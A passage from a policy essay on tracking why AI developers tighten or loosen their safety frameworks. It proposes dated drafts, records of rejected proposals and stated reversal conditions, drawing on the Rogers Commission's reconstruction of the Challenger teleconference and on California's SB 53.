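Competition can also make a policy stricter. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI after Amodei had promised them at Anthropic, and OpenAI's commitment was not drift. Researchers therefore have to record the direction of a change and its likely cause. Even with that record, a loosened rule may be reasonable if good evidence shows that the precaution achieved nothing, and a tightened rule may be for show.

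#### Records that would help

The Rogers Commission could reconstruct the teleconference because it had Thiokol's original recommendation, the final fax, and sworn testimony about the two hours in between. People outside an AI company usually have only the finished versions of its safety framework and its explanation of the changes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed framework and their reasons for changing it, but a company can write one document to satisfy the law and keep its main safety policy in another.

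A better record would include dated drafts, who proposed each change, what evidence they cited and when the company first had that evidence. If a draft relaxing a rule existed six months before a competitor's release, the release didn't cause the draft. If staff asked for a stricter rule in May and got it in August, the record would show the delay. The record should also include proposals that managers rejected, because a company that ignores a warning may produce no revision to study.

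A developer could also state a condition for reversing each change. If it relaxed a safeguard because it had found the risk to be small, it could name the test result that would lead it to restore the safeguard. If it did so because of competitors, it could name the agreement or law that would lead it to restore the safeguard. Reviewers could then check whether the condition had been met and what the developer did next.

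Companies won't publish all of this, since the drafts may contain trade secrets or help an attacker. METR's staff at Anthropic could read such records and report only whether the stated reason for a revision matched what people had written at the time.
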